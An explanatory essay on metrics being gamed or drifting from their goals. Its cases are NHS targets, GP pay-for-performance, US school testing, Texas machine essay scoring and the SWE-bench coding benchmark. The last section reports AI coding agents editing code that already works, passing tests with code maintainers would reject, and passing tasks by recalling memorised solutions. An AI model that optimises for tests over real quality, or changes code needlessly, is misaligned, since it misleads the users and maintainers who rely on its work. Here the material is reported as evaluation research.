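Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. No one had systematically audited the data, and ministers who wanted good news had little reason to start. Patient surveys offer some independent evidence. In 2004–05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been seen in that time. The gap suggests that hospitals overstated their performance, although patients can also misjudge how long they waited. The patients' figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter. In a comparison of the UK's four health systems, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research,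 Nicholas Timmins had "no doubt" that the approach had worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

### Paying family doctors by the point

In April 2004 the NHS in all four UK countries began paying family doctors under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Most British family doctors work in small practices that they own, under contract to the NHS. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as partly a bargain over pay. Doctors would deliver better care, and the government would raise their incomes, which both sides thought necessary to improve morale and recruitment. At the start, about 150 indicators determined 20–25% of a practice's income.

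About half of the indicators were clinical, such as the share of patients with diabetes whose blood pressure is under control. Each carries a number of points, a lower threshold and an upper threshold. NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) gives the formula:

points earned = (achievement − lower threshold) ÷ (upper threshold − lower threshold) × points available

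For example, one current indicator offers 41 points for controlling blood pressure in patients under 80 who have heart disease or have had a stroke, excluding those who are frail. Points rise from zero when 40% of these patients are controlled to the full 41 at 90%, so a practice that reaches 65% earns 20.5. Improving from 90% to 95% earns nothing more. Each patient counts only as controlled or not controlled, much as an applicant's LSAT score counted for a law school only as above or below the median. A practice therefore earns nothing when a doctor brings a dangerously high reading most of the way down to the target.

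The NHS's software collects most of the data automatically from practices' computers. It recognises only standard clinical codes, along with their dates and facts such as the patient's age. A doctor who advises a patient to stop smoking and records this only in a typed sentence gets no credit for it without also entering the right code.

Doctors may exclude patients for whom an indicator is unsuitable. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) reports that exclusions in 2005–06 averaged 3% for measurements, such as taking blood pressure, and 13% for treatments. Without exclusions, a practice would lose money for not giving a dying patient a pointless drug. But a practice could also use exclusions to remove difficult patients from its figures.

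By 2007 each point was worth £125 to a practice, adjusted for its number of patients and how common each disease was among them. The maximum of 1,000 points came to about £31,000 per doctor. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for 28 indicators in the 2004 and 2006 versions of the framework with estimates of the lives and healthy years those indicators could save, and found no relationship.

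### What improved and what fell behind

British family doctors were already improving their care before the payments began in 2004, partly because of new clinical guidelines. Simply comparing the years before and after would therefore overstate the effect of the payments. The better studies estimate the earlier trend and test whether care improved more than it would have if that trend had continued.

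*Effects of Pay for Performance on the Quality of Primary Care in England* (Campbell, Reeves and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2009) used medical records from 42 practices in 1998 and 2003, before the payments began, and again in 2005 and 2007. The average quality score for asthma care rose from about 60 out of 100 in 1998 to 70 in 2003, and then to 84 in 2005. Diabetes care also improved faster than before. Heart disease care rose from 76 to 85 between 2003 and 2005, but it had already been improving quickly, and the researchers found no significant acceleration. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three conditions, and aspects of asthma and heart disease care that earned practices no payment had got worse.

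Campbell and colleagues also surveyed patients, who reported no significant change in access to care or in how doctors treated them personally. Continuity of care, which broadly means seeing the same doctor each time, had been steady before 2004 but dropped when the payments began and stayed lower. Ho and colleagues describe the drop as statistically significant but small.

Continuity earned no points, and the framework may have made it harder to provide. *The impact of remuneration, extrinsic and intrinsic incentives on interprofessional primary care*, a review of research on payment, describes nurses taking on more of the care of long-term conditions, and consultations that had to cover both the patient's concerns and the framework's requirements. A woman who comes in about her headaches may spend part of a short appointment answering questions about smoking. A separate target also put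 pressure on continuity by requiring practices to offer an appointment within 48 hours, which can mean seeing whichever doctor is free. Continuity remained a concern as the framework became a smaller part of doctors' income. In *Is continuity of primary care declining in England?*, Tammes, Morris and colleagues (2021) used surveys from 2012 to 2017, when that share was falling, to study the decline in continuity.

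Doran and colleagues tested more directly whether paid work displaced unpaid work. They used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices and started from 428 possible indicators of good care. They rejected any for which the medical evidence, coding rules or payment had changed during the study, because such changes could distort the results. That left 23 activities that earned points and 19 that did not. They projected each activity's trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared it with what practices later did.

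In the first year of payment, 22 of the 23 paid activities exceeded their projections, by 1.2% to 37.7%. The four largest gains, all above 30%, were in recording whether patients smoked. By the third year, 14 were still ahead of their projections, but six had fallen behind.

The unpaid activities showed no overall change in the first year. By the third, unpaid measurements such as blood tests were 5.6% below projection on average, and seven of the nine were significantly below it. Unpaid prescribing also fell below projection overall, though only four of the ten prescribing activities were significantly below it and one was above. Ho and colleagues put the median shortfall in prescribing at only 0.2 percentage points.

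Care can improve and still fall behind its earlier trend. Suppose practices gave a certain blood test to 40% of the patients who needed it in one year, 44% in the next and 48% in the year after. On that trend, they would reach 64% four years later. If they reached only 58%, they would be testing a larger share of patients than before, but six points less than expected. Most of the shortfall in the study was like this, because all groups of activities, paid and unpaid, improved over the period. The result is consistent with the effort-splitting described earlier, though the loss was small. It also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Doran and colleagues couldn't test this, because the payments started everywhere at once and left no unpaid practices for comparison.

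Ho and colleagues combined evidence from 11 studies. The median paid indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its earlier trend after one year, but only 0.7 points above it after three. Some practices were already close to 100% and had little room to improve. The gains were larger for tasks that take some organising, such as screening the eyes of people with diabetes. The median for these tasks was 24.3 points above trend after one year and 10.1 after three.

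Evidence about patients' health is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research that found hospital admissions for conditions covered by the framework had fallen by 7.7% relative to unrelated admissions by the third year, although other policies may have contributed. Deaths from those conditions fell no faster than other countries' experience would suggest.

### What happened when the payments stopped

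In 2014 the NHS in England removed many indicators from the framework. Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, followed 12 of them through the records of about 2,800 practices. Recorded quality fell in the first year for all 12, while six indicators that still earned money hardly changed. The largest drop, 62 percentage points, was in lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Doctors had more likely stopped recording most of this advice than stopped giving it, or the earlier codes had stood for very brief conversations. But thyroid tests for people with an underactive thyroid also fell, by 12 percentage points. Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so doctors probably ordered fewer tests.

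Scotland abolished the whole framework in April 2016 to cut bureaucracy and give doctors more time for patients, but it kept collecting some of the data for three years. In *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023) used this data to compare Scotland with England, where the payments continued, on 16 indicators. After one year, 12 of the 16 had fallen significantly relative to England, and after three years, 10 were significantly lower. The size of the fall depended heavily on the type of indicator.

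| Type of indicator | Change relative to England after three years, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Care plans for serious mental illness | −40.2 |
| Foot checks for people with diabetes | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control (six indicators) | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (three indicators) | −2.1 to −5.0 |
| Flu vaccination and drugs against blood clots (five indicators) | −1.4 to −3.9, none statistically significant |

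The indicators at the top of the table depended most on what staff chose to enter. A practice earned its points for a mental health care plan by ticking a box to confirm that the plan existed, and it didn't have to show that the plan was complete or any good. When the payments ended, some practices may have stopped writing plans, while others may have kept writing them without ticking the box. The earlier figures may also have overstated how many patients had a useful plan.

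The blood pressure figures are also ambiguous because doctors can type a reading into a coded field, which the software counts, or into free-text notes, which it ignores. The framework treats a missing reading as a failure to control the patient's blood pressure, so a practice's figures can get worse even when its patients' health doesn't. Some doctors had also been selective with readings while the payments lasted. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower, and closer to the target, than those taken at other times of the year.

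Blood sugar results and prescriptions changed least, and they are the best evidence of what happened to care itself because computers record them almost automatically. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care and that less complete recording accounted for some of the rest of the change. They had no data on care that had never earned points, so they couldn't tell whether Scottish doctors used the time saved for something more valuable to patients.

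After payments for managing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, began in 2006, doctors recorded a growing share of cases as "resolved", according to Quinn, Hosier and colleagues (2022) in *An interrupted time-series analysis of the effects of withdrawal of financial incentives*. Patients whose condition is recorded as resolved no longer count in the practice's figures. The label may have been right for some of them, but others could miss treatment they still needed to prevent a stroke.

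Several years of payment seem to have created only a weak habit of checking weight, cholesterol and alcohol use in people with serious mental illness. Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, found that the number of checks changed immediately when the NHS removed the indicators and again when it restored them. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, practices could leave the framework without losing money and join a local scheme meant to encourage more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices did so, and that performance on the national indicators fell only slightly. These practices moved to another set of incentives, though, so their experience doesn't show what doctors do without any.

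### The framework in 2025 and 2026

England, Wales and Northern Ireland still use the framework. Primary Care IT's *Quality Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, a guide for practices, says that for 2025/26 NHS England retired a group of indicators, protected the income attached to them and put more emphasis on preventing heart disease and strokes. This left 564 points, according to NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2025/26* (2025), down from 1,000 in 2007.

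The total rose to 582 points in 2026/27. Pulse's *GP contract to include QOF ‘refinements’ and additional points worth £25m* values the 18 extra points at about £25 million across England. At that rate, the whole framework would be worth roughly £800 million. The BMA, the doctors' trade union, reports in *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026) that NHS England imposed the changes after the doctors' negotiating committee rejected that year's contract offer. The union is particularly worried about the funding and workload of two new obesity indicators.

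One of the changes addresses a long-standing weakness of thresholds, which is that they don't reward improvement below them. For one of the childhood vaccination indicators, a practice used to earn nothing unless it vaccinated at least 86% of the children. A practice in an area where many parents were reluctant would get no reward for raising its rate from 50% to 60%. Practices can now earn points for improving on their own past average, and this one would receive 5 of the 18 available. Each practice gets the higher of its points for improvement and its points under the old rule, so those with high rates don't lose by the change.

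Another new indicator offers 13 points for shared decision-making and drug treatment in obesity. In a shared decision, the doctor explains the options and the patient helps choose. The payment software can count coded entries, but it can't judge the conversation behind them. Practices don't routinely have to send NHS England anything beyond the automatically collected data, although local NHS bodies may ask to inspect a sample of patient records. NHS England also tells practices not to rely only on the framework's lists of patients when planning care, because some people who need a treatment don't meet the coded criteria for it.

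## School writing graded by machine

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by their students' scores on state tests, mainly in reading and mathematics. People still graded most of the essays on these tests, so the law's effects on teaching show what high-stakes testing did before machines graded much writing.

Many school districts moved teaching time to the tested subjects. The Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 349 districts. Klein (2007) reported that 44% of them had cut time from other subjects, by a total of about 141 minutes a week, to concentrate on reading and mathematics. In elementary schools, 36% of districts had cut time for social studies by an average of 76 minutes a week, 28% had cut science by 75 minutes, and 20% had cut recess by 50 minutes. Districts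 reported these changes themselves, but they had little reason to exaggerate their cuts to science. For a child who could barely read, more reading lessons may have been worth the loss.

Rising scores on the state tests couldn't show whether students had learned more. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, uses the term "test score inflation" for gains on a high-stakes test that far outpace gains on a low-stakes one. In 1991, Koretz and colleagues published a study of a district that had replaced its official test. Scores dropped when the new test came in and recovered within a few years. When the researchers then gave students the old test, which no longer had consequences, the students did much worse than earlier students had. The recovery seemed to come more from familiarity with the new test than from better mathematics. The article *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence thin,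 partly because the researchers named neither the district nor the tests. It also objects that they ruled out deliberate cheating by educators as a cause.

Comparisons across states suggest that inflation was common, as Campbell's law would predict. They compare state test scores with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students and has no consequences for their schools. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, the economist Brian Jacob found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008) also reported that state scores had risen significantly more than NAEP scores since the law was adopted. A gap between two tests doesn't by itself prove that teachers drilled students for one of them, though, because the tests may cover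 different material.

### How a computer marks an essay

Machines have long graded multiple-choice tests, but those tests can't show whether a student can write. Automated essay scoring extends machine grading to writing by predicting the mark a trained person would give. Texas uses it for the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Cambium Assessment, the contractor that runs the software, described the method in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

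The developer of a grading program starts with answers that people have already marked. Texas gathered 3,000 and had people score them in two rounds, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). Software then turns each answer into numbers called features. In Texas, some features describe the quality of the writing, such as spelling, grammar, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others relate to its meaning. In other systems, a language model processes the text directly, so nobody has to choose the features, but developers can still adjust the model until its marks match the human ones.

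In Texas, two markers each give an essay up to 3 points for ideas and up to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar, which makes a total of 10. One statistical model predicts the first marker's score and another predicts the second's. Each gives a probability to every possible mark, and the software picks the likeliest total. Suppose the first model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to conventions marks of 0, 1 and 2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The two marks can add up to 2 in three ways, with a combined probability of

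(0.2 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.39

The student gets 2 out of 4 because that is the most likely total. The software estimates what two people would have decided and has no independent standard of good writing.

Success therefore means agreement with human markers, which developers check on essays they kept out of the training data. The simplest measure is how often the two marks are identical. Another, quadratic weighted kappa, squares the size of each disagreement, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Texas requires at least 0.70 for essays, and the software reached between 0.81 and 0.92 in a random sample from spring 2024.

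Human markers often disagree, so matching them is not a very demanding standard. Two people gave the same essay the same mark for ideas only 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the grade level. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the models agreed with a human marker more often than a second human did.

A program can agree with people while measuring something else. Suppose half of 100 essays are well argued. Of the 50 good ones, 45 are also long and correctly spelled, and of the 50 bad ones, 45 are short and full of mistakes. A program that checks only length and spelling will agree with a careful reader about 90 of the essays. If 30 of the students who wrote short, weak essays learn to write long, correctly spelled ones that argue no better, agreement falls to 60, even though the program hasn't changed. Length and spelling stop being good proxies once students aim at them. A new sample of human marks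 would reveal the problem, provided the markers had time to follow the arguments.

### Perelman's nonsense essays

Les Perelman, a retired MIT professor, set out to show how poorly such proxies could measure good writing. His program, the BABEL Generator, writes a grammatical but meaningless essay in under two seconds. One sample begins with the words "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will". Engadget's *Essay generator can spew out BS, still get you an 'A'* (2014) reported that these essays could score 90% or better on automated tests. Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that they consistently got high scores from every system tested, including e-rater, which the testing company ETS uses for the Graduate Record Exam, a graduate school admissions test. He told Education Week (2014) that a machine that gives incoherent nonsense a high score isn't grading human communication.

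Supporters of automated scoring had several replies. Engadget reports that such systems can grade 16,000 essays in 20 seconds, and a program gives the same essay the same mark every time, which a tired person may not. Advocates also cited a demonstration in which computers' marks aligned reasonably well with those of human scorers. On the graduate exam, e-rater provided only one of the two scores for each essay, so nonsense would still have had to get past a human reader.

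ETS research by Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, showed that a filter could flag the generator's nonsense essays without harming a large set of essays written in good faith. They acknowledged that the generator was only one way to game the system, and urged developers to measure more of what makes writing good. Perelman replied in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the filter "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student could run the generator during an exam. The BABEL experiment was meant to show that students could use the same proxies for good writing, such as rare words, in their own essays, but it did not measure how many do.

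All of this concerns older software. A language model would probably detect that one sentence doesn't follow from the next, so gibberish is a weak test of newer graders. Fluent, well-organised prose with a poor argument would be a harder test, and an ambitious student is more likely to write that than gibberish.

### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas had a practical reason to automate grading. Starting in 2022–23, its legislature required at least a quarter of the points on the STAAR test to come from questions that aren't multiple choice. The redesigned test had six to seven times as many written answers as the old one, with essays in every tested grade. Students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the state had to report results within 21 days. The state estimated that grading everything by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. From 2023 to 2024, it saved about $9.8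 million by hiring fewer scorers, according to The Austin Chronicle.

Automatic grading helped Texas add writing to its English test. Multiple choice had been the cheap way to grade English, but it left out writing altogether. Without automation or more money, Texas would have struggled to ask every third grader for an essay.

Software scores every answer first. The state then sends people a random sample of about 10% of the answers, along with any that have unusual features or a low reliability estimate from the software. In spring 2024 people marked 28.2% of the 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts, and their marks were final. The state had good reason to send people the essays with low reliability estimates, because the software scored these badly, with a kappa below 0.70 in 14 of 16 comparisons. Human markers also agreed with each other less often on these essays. But if the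 software gives an original essay the wrong mark and rates that mark as reliable, the student must depend on the random check or an appeal.

### The dispute over zeros

In the first round of automated scoring, in December 2023, about eight in ten written answers on the English II exam got zero, according to the teachers' union Texas AFT. Roughly a quarter had got zero the previous spring, when people scored them all. State officials replied that many students who take the exam in the autumn have already failed it once. This makes the two rounds hard to compare, but it can't explain complaints about other rounds. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told NBC DFW that 45% to 50% of students were getting zeros, depending on the grade. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres, says the zeros were correct because students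 had gone off topic or not answered the question.

The best evidence suggests that the software was not generally harsher than people. In the random sample of essays from spring 2024, which both people and software marked, people gave third graders an average of 1.93 out of 6 for ideas, and the software gave 1.99. The averages in other grades were also close. The marking rules make zeros likely whether a person or software applies them. An essay with a controlling idea can still get zero for ideas if it is badly organised and barely develops the idea, and any essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions.

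The comparison leaves out essays that the software automatically scores as zero, though. These are essays of eight words or fewer, essays in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or instructions, refusals such as "I don't know", and answers mostly in Spanish. In spring 2024, about 10% of all essays and 16% of third graders' essays got zeros under these rules. Most of these zeros were probably deserved, but the state didn't send the essays to human markers, so the agreement figures can't be used to confirm this.

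Third-grade essay scores have remained strange. Cave (2026) reports in *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, written for a teachers' association, that about half of third graders got zero in spring 2026 and nobody got 9 or 10. Cave mentions automated grading as a concern, but also asks whether the question and marking rules were too hard for eight- and nine-year-olds.

A group of school districts sued the state in 2024. Their *Amended Petition for Declaratory Judgment and Application for Temporary Injunctive Relief* (2024) objected to computer scoring, among other things. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the claims in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The state had called testing experts, while the districts had called none. One of the state's experts, Andrew Ho of Harvard, testified that the software "does better" than a second human reader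 would. The judges ruled on whether the districts had a legal case and did not test the scoring themselves.

### What rescoring showed

Texas schools can ask for a person to mark an answer again. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports a sharp rise in these requests, which went from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about 21% of those submitted, compared with 28% in 2025.

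These high rates would be unsurprising even if the software marked as well as a person. Human markers in the 2024 sample disagreed about the ideas mark on 31% to 40% of essays, so a second reader would have given a higher mark to roughly 16% to 20% of essays through ordinary disagreement. Districts also submit the answers they think deserve more, and the state never lowers a score on review. The appeals court also pointed out that rescoring shows whether two graders agreed, but not which one was right.

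In the 2026 figures, computers had given 58% of the scores that were later raised and people 42%, although people mark only about a quarter of all answers. These figures don't show which is more accurate, partly because people get many of the hardest answers to mark. Comparing their error rates would require knowing how many of the submitted answers each had marked.

The 2025 third-grade results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring and 85% of them came back higher, nearly 40% by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted. Dallas chose which tests to send, so the figures don't show how common large errors were, but some clearly occurred.

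At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 tests resubmitted for review came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. A review costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the school's principal doubted that parents there, most of them on low incomes, would take that risk. Whether a wrong mark is noticed can therefore depend on whether the district is willing to risk the fee.

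Texas has since made some of this checking automatic. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, the state rescores an essay whenever the student is within one point of the next performance level. A new law, House Bill 8, requires automatic rescoring, done by hand, from 2027–28, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. Automatic rescoring protects students just below the next level, but a badly undermarked essay can leave a student several points below it.

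A separate review in September 2026 raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but the essay software had not marked any of the answers involved. Students had typed in these answers as words, numbers or short phrases, The Texas Tribune reported, and reviewers gave credit where the original rules had been too narrow. The state gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" for "first".

### Whether writing and teaching have changed

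There is much less evidence that machine scoring has changed how students write or teachers teach. Defender Network reported a prediction that teachers may feel they need to change their methods so that students do well on the new exams. A former grader told The Austin Chronicle that a fantasy story could earn full credit 15 years ago, and suspected that the software would mark flowery writing too low. This is an informed worry that creativity will not be scored, but the grader did not compare any marks.

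One teacher, Sarah Walker, has described changing how she prepares students for machine grading. Walker, who teaches tenth-grade English in Austin, tells students that a machine will grade their essays, and recalled using AI to score one of their practice essays so that they could get feedback from the kind of evaluator they would face. State officials say their software is quite different from chatbots such as ChatGPT. If Walker used a chatbot, the students were learning to write for different software from the kind that would score their test. She has also moved most writing back to pencil and paper, but she did that to stop students using AI to write. Asked about the scoring software, she said she would probably rather the state spent money on classrooms than on people to read the tests.

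Even if more students start writing to a formula, the machine may not be the cause. Under the Texas marking rules, essays lose marks for poor organisation whether a person or a program grades them, so teachers had reason to drill introductions and conclusions before the software arrived. Texas could check whether the software has its own effect, because each spring it starts with models built on older essays and has people mark a random sample. If students were learning to satisfy the software without writing better, the older models would increasingly give higher marks than people did to the same essays.

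## Software that passes its tests

A computer can run software and check what it does, whereas a program that marks essays can only predict what a reader would think. Programmers check software with tests, which are short programs that call some part of it and compare the result with the correct one. Tests are fast and repeatable, so AI developers use them as verifiable rewards in training. They are also the basis of SWE-bench, a benchmark that AI companies widely used to show how well their models could program.

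*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change. On GitHub, a website that hosts such projects, a user reports a fault by posting an issue. A contributor then proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. One SymPy function is meant to find every number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a number a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. For example, when n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 are divisible by 17, so the function should have included 0 in its results.

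An AI model gets the text of the issue and SymPy's code from just before a person fixed the fault, but not the human fix or the tests. After the model edits the code, a program runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the fault is gone. Tests in the second set passed both times, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

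Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 Python projects. They kept the merged changes that resolved an issue, included changes to the tests, and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. These tasks required a model to find the right place to make a change in projects averaging 438,000 lines. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. By early 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%.

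### What the tests leave out

The filtering favoured small, clearly defined tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the engineers who checked the tasks thought an experienced colleague could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. About 87% of the tasks were bug fixes, and nearly half came from a single project, the web framework Django. Tasks that involve designing a new feature or working out what a vague request means rarely pass all the filters.

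The filtering also removed most of the conversation. In a real project, a maintainer may ask the contributor to explain the change, split it up, use an existing function or follow the project's conventions, and the contributor then revises it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an AI-written change to documentation that recommended one version of a function. A reviewer pointed out that users more commonly called a different version, which was in a file the change hadn't touched. Of 92,042 review comments on AI-written changes, 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change, and Farrag's method probably missed many others. Human-written changes drew similar comments.

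Research that Farrag reviews found that most problems people catch in code review concern how easy the code is to understand and change, not what it visibly does. Tests mainly check what the code does. Maintainers use both tests and review, but a model's score on SWE-bench depends only on the tests.

Maintainers also have to decide whether to change anything. Duplicates can make up as much as 49% of a project's bug reports, and some reports describe faults that somebody has already fixed. Every SWE-bench task requires a change, so the score can't reward a model for leaving the code alone. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, which are AI models that can edit files and run programs by themselves, would leave working code alone. It took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix to each, and then gave the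 agents the old bug report. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

Telling the agents to reproduce the fault first did not help. Telling them that they could then either fix it or leave the code alone made them correctly leave it alone more often, up from 65% to 80.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. But when a fault had been only partly fixed, the same instruction made them wrongly leave the code alone more often, up from 71% to 81% of cases for Claude and from 77% to 94% for GPT. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the bias towards acting comes from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

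### METR's studies of code that passes

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 gave early evidence that code can pass its tests without being ready to merge. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original work.

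The sample was small, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In March 2026 METR published a larger study that addressed both weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks, and either accepted each one or requested revisions and gave a main reason. Five models had written the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

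Maintainers can disagree with each other, or with their own past decisions, so METR also measured how often they rejected good work by people. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the reviewers who or what had written any change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They rated about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many rejections were over minor remaining details that maintainers judge differently.

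METR therefore expressed each model's result as a percentage of the human one:

adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an acceptable change ÷ 0.68

A model whose changes are acceptable on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50% (0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 0.5). The automatic score needs no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

After adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects and stayed about the same when METR counted any change that maintainers rated as more than 80% finished.

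The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting code that had passed:

- the change didn't properly solve the problem, or had bugs of its own;
- it broke other code in the project;
- the code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The first two are faults in what the software does, which better tests could have caught. Code quality is an unscored value in the sense used here, because the tests would give the same result however the code was written. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker in this area than the Claude models.

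METR's study gives good evidence that the gap existed, but very little about whether it was growing or shrinking. Adjusted acceptance rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but the estimate was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

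METR favoured the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which the August study had found in every change that passed. But the models were at a disadvantage in having only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR also thinks that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human changes from their projects' history, which would have raised the 68% baseline and so lowered every model's adjusted score. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and the newest of them dates from late 2025.

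### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI found that the tests, which METR found too lenient, also rejected correct solutions. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark.

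The SymPy task was one of them. The human-written change that restored the missing root also dealt with two other issues, and its tests cover all three. The description given to the models mentions only the missing root, so models often fix it correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for features their descriptions didn't mention.

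Another 35.5% had tests that required one particular way of solving the problem. In Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the person who resolved an issue wrote a function called `get_annotation`. The tests load that function by name, although the issue never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. As with Wei's list of Dutch soccer players, the task changes, because the model now has to solve the problem the way one contributor did.

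A model can still pass such a test if it remembers the contributor's solution. The projects are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from around version 4.1 of Django. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of tasks or their solutions from memory. A rising score could therefore mean that a model remembered more of these projects' history, without being any better at programming.

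OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI attributes these problems partly to where the tasks come from. Contributors and maintainers had often worked out what they wanted in a long exchange, and the contributor then wrote tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

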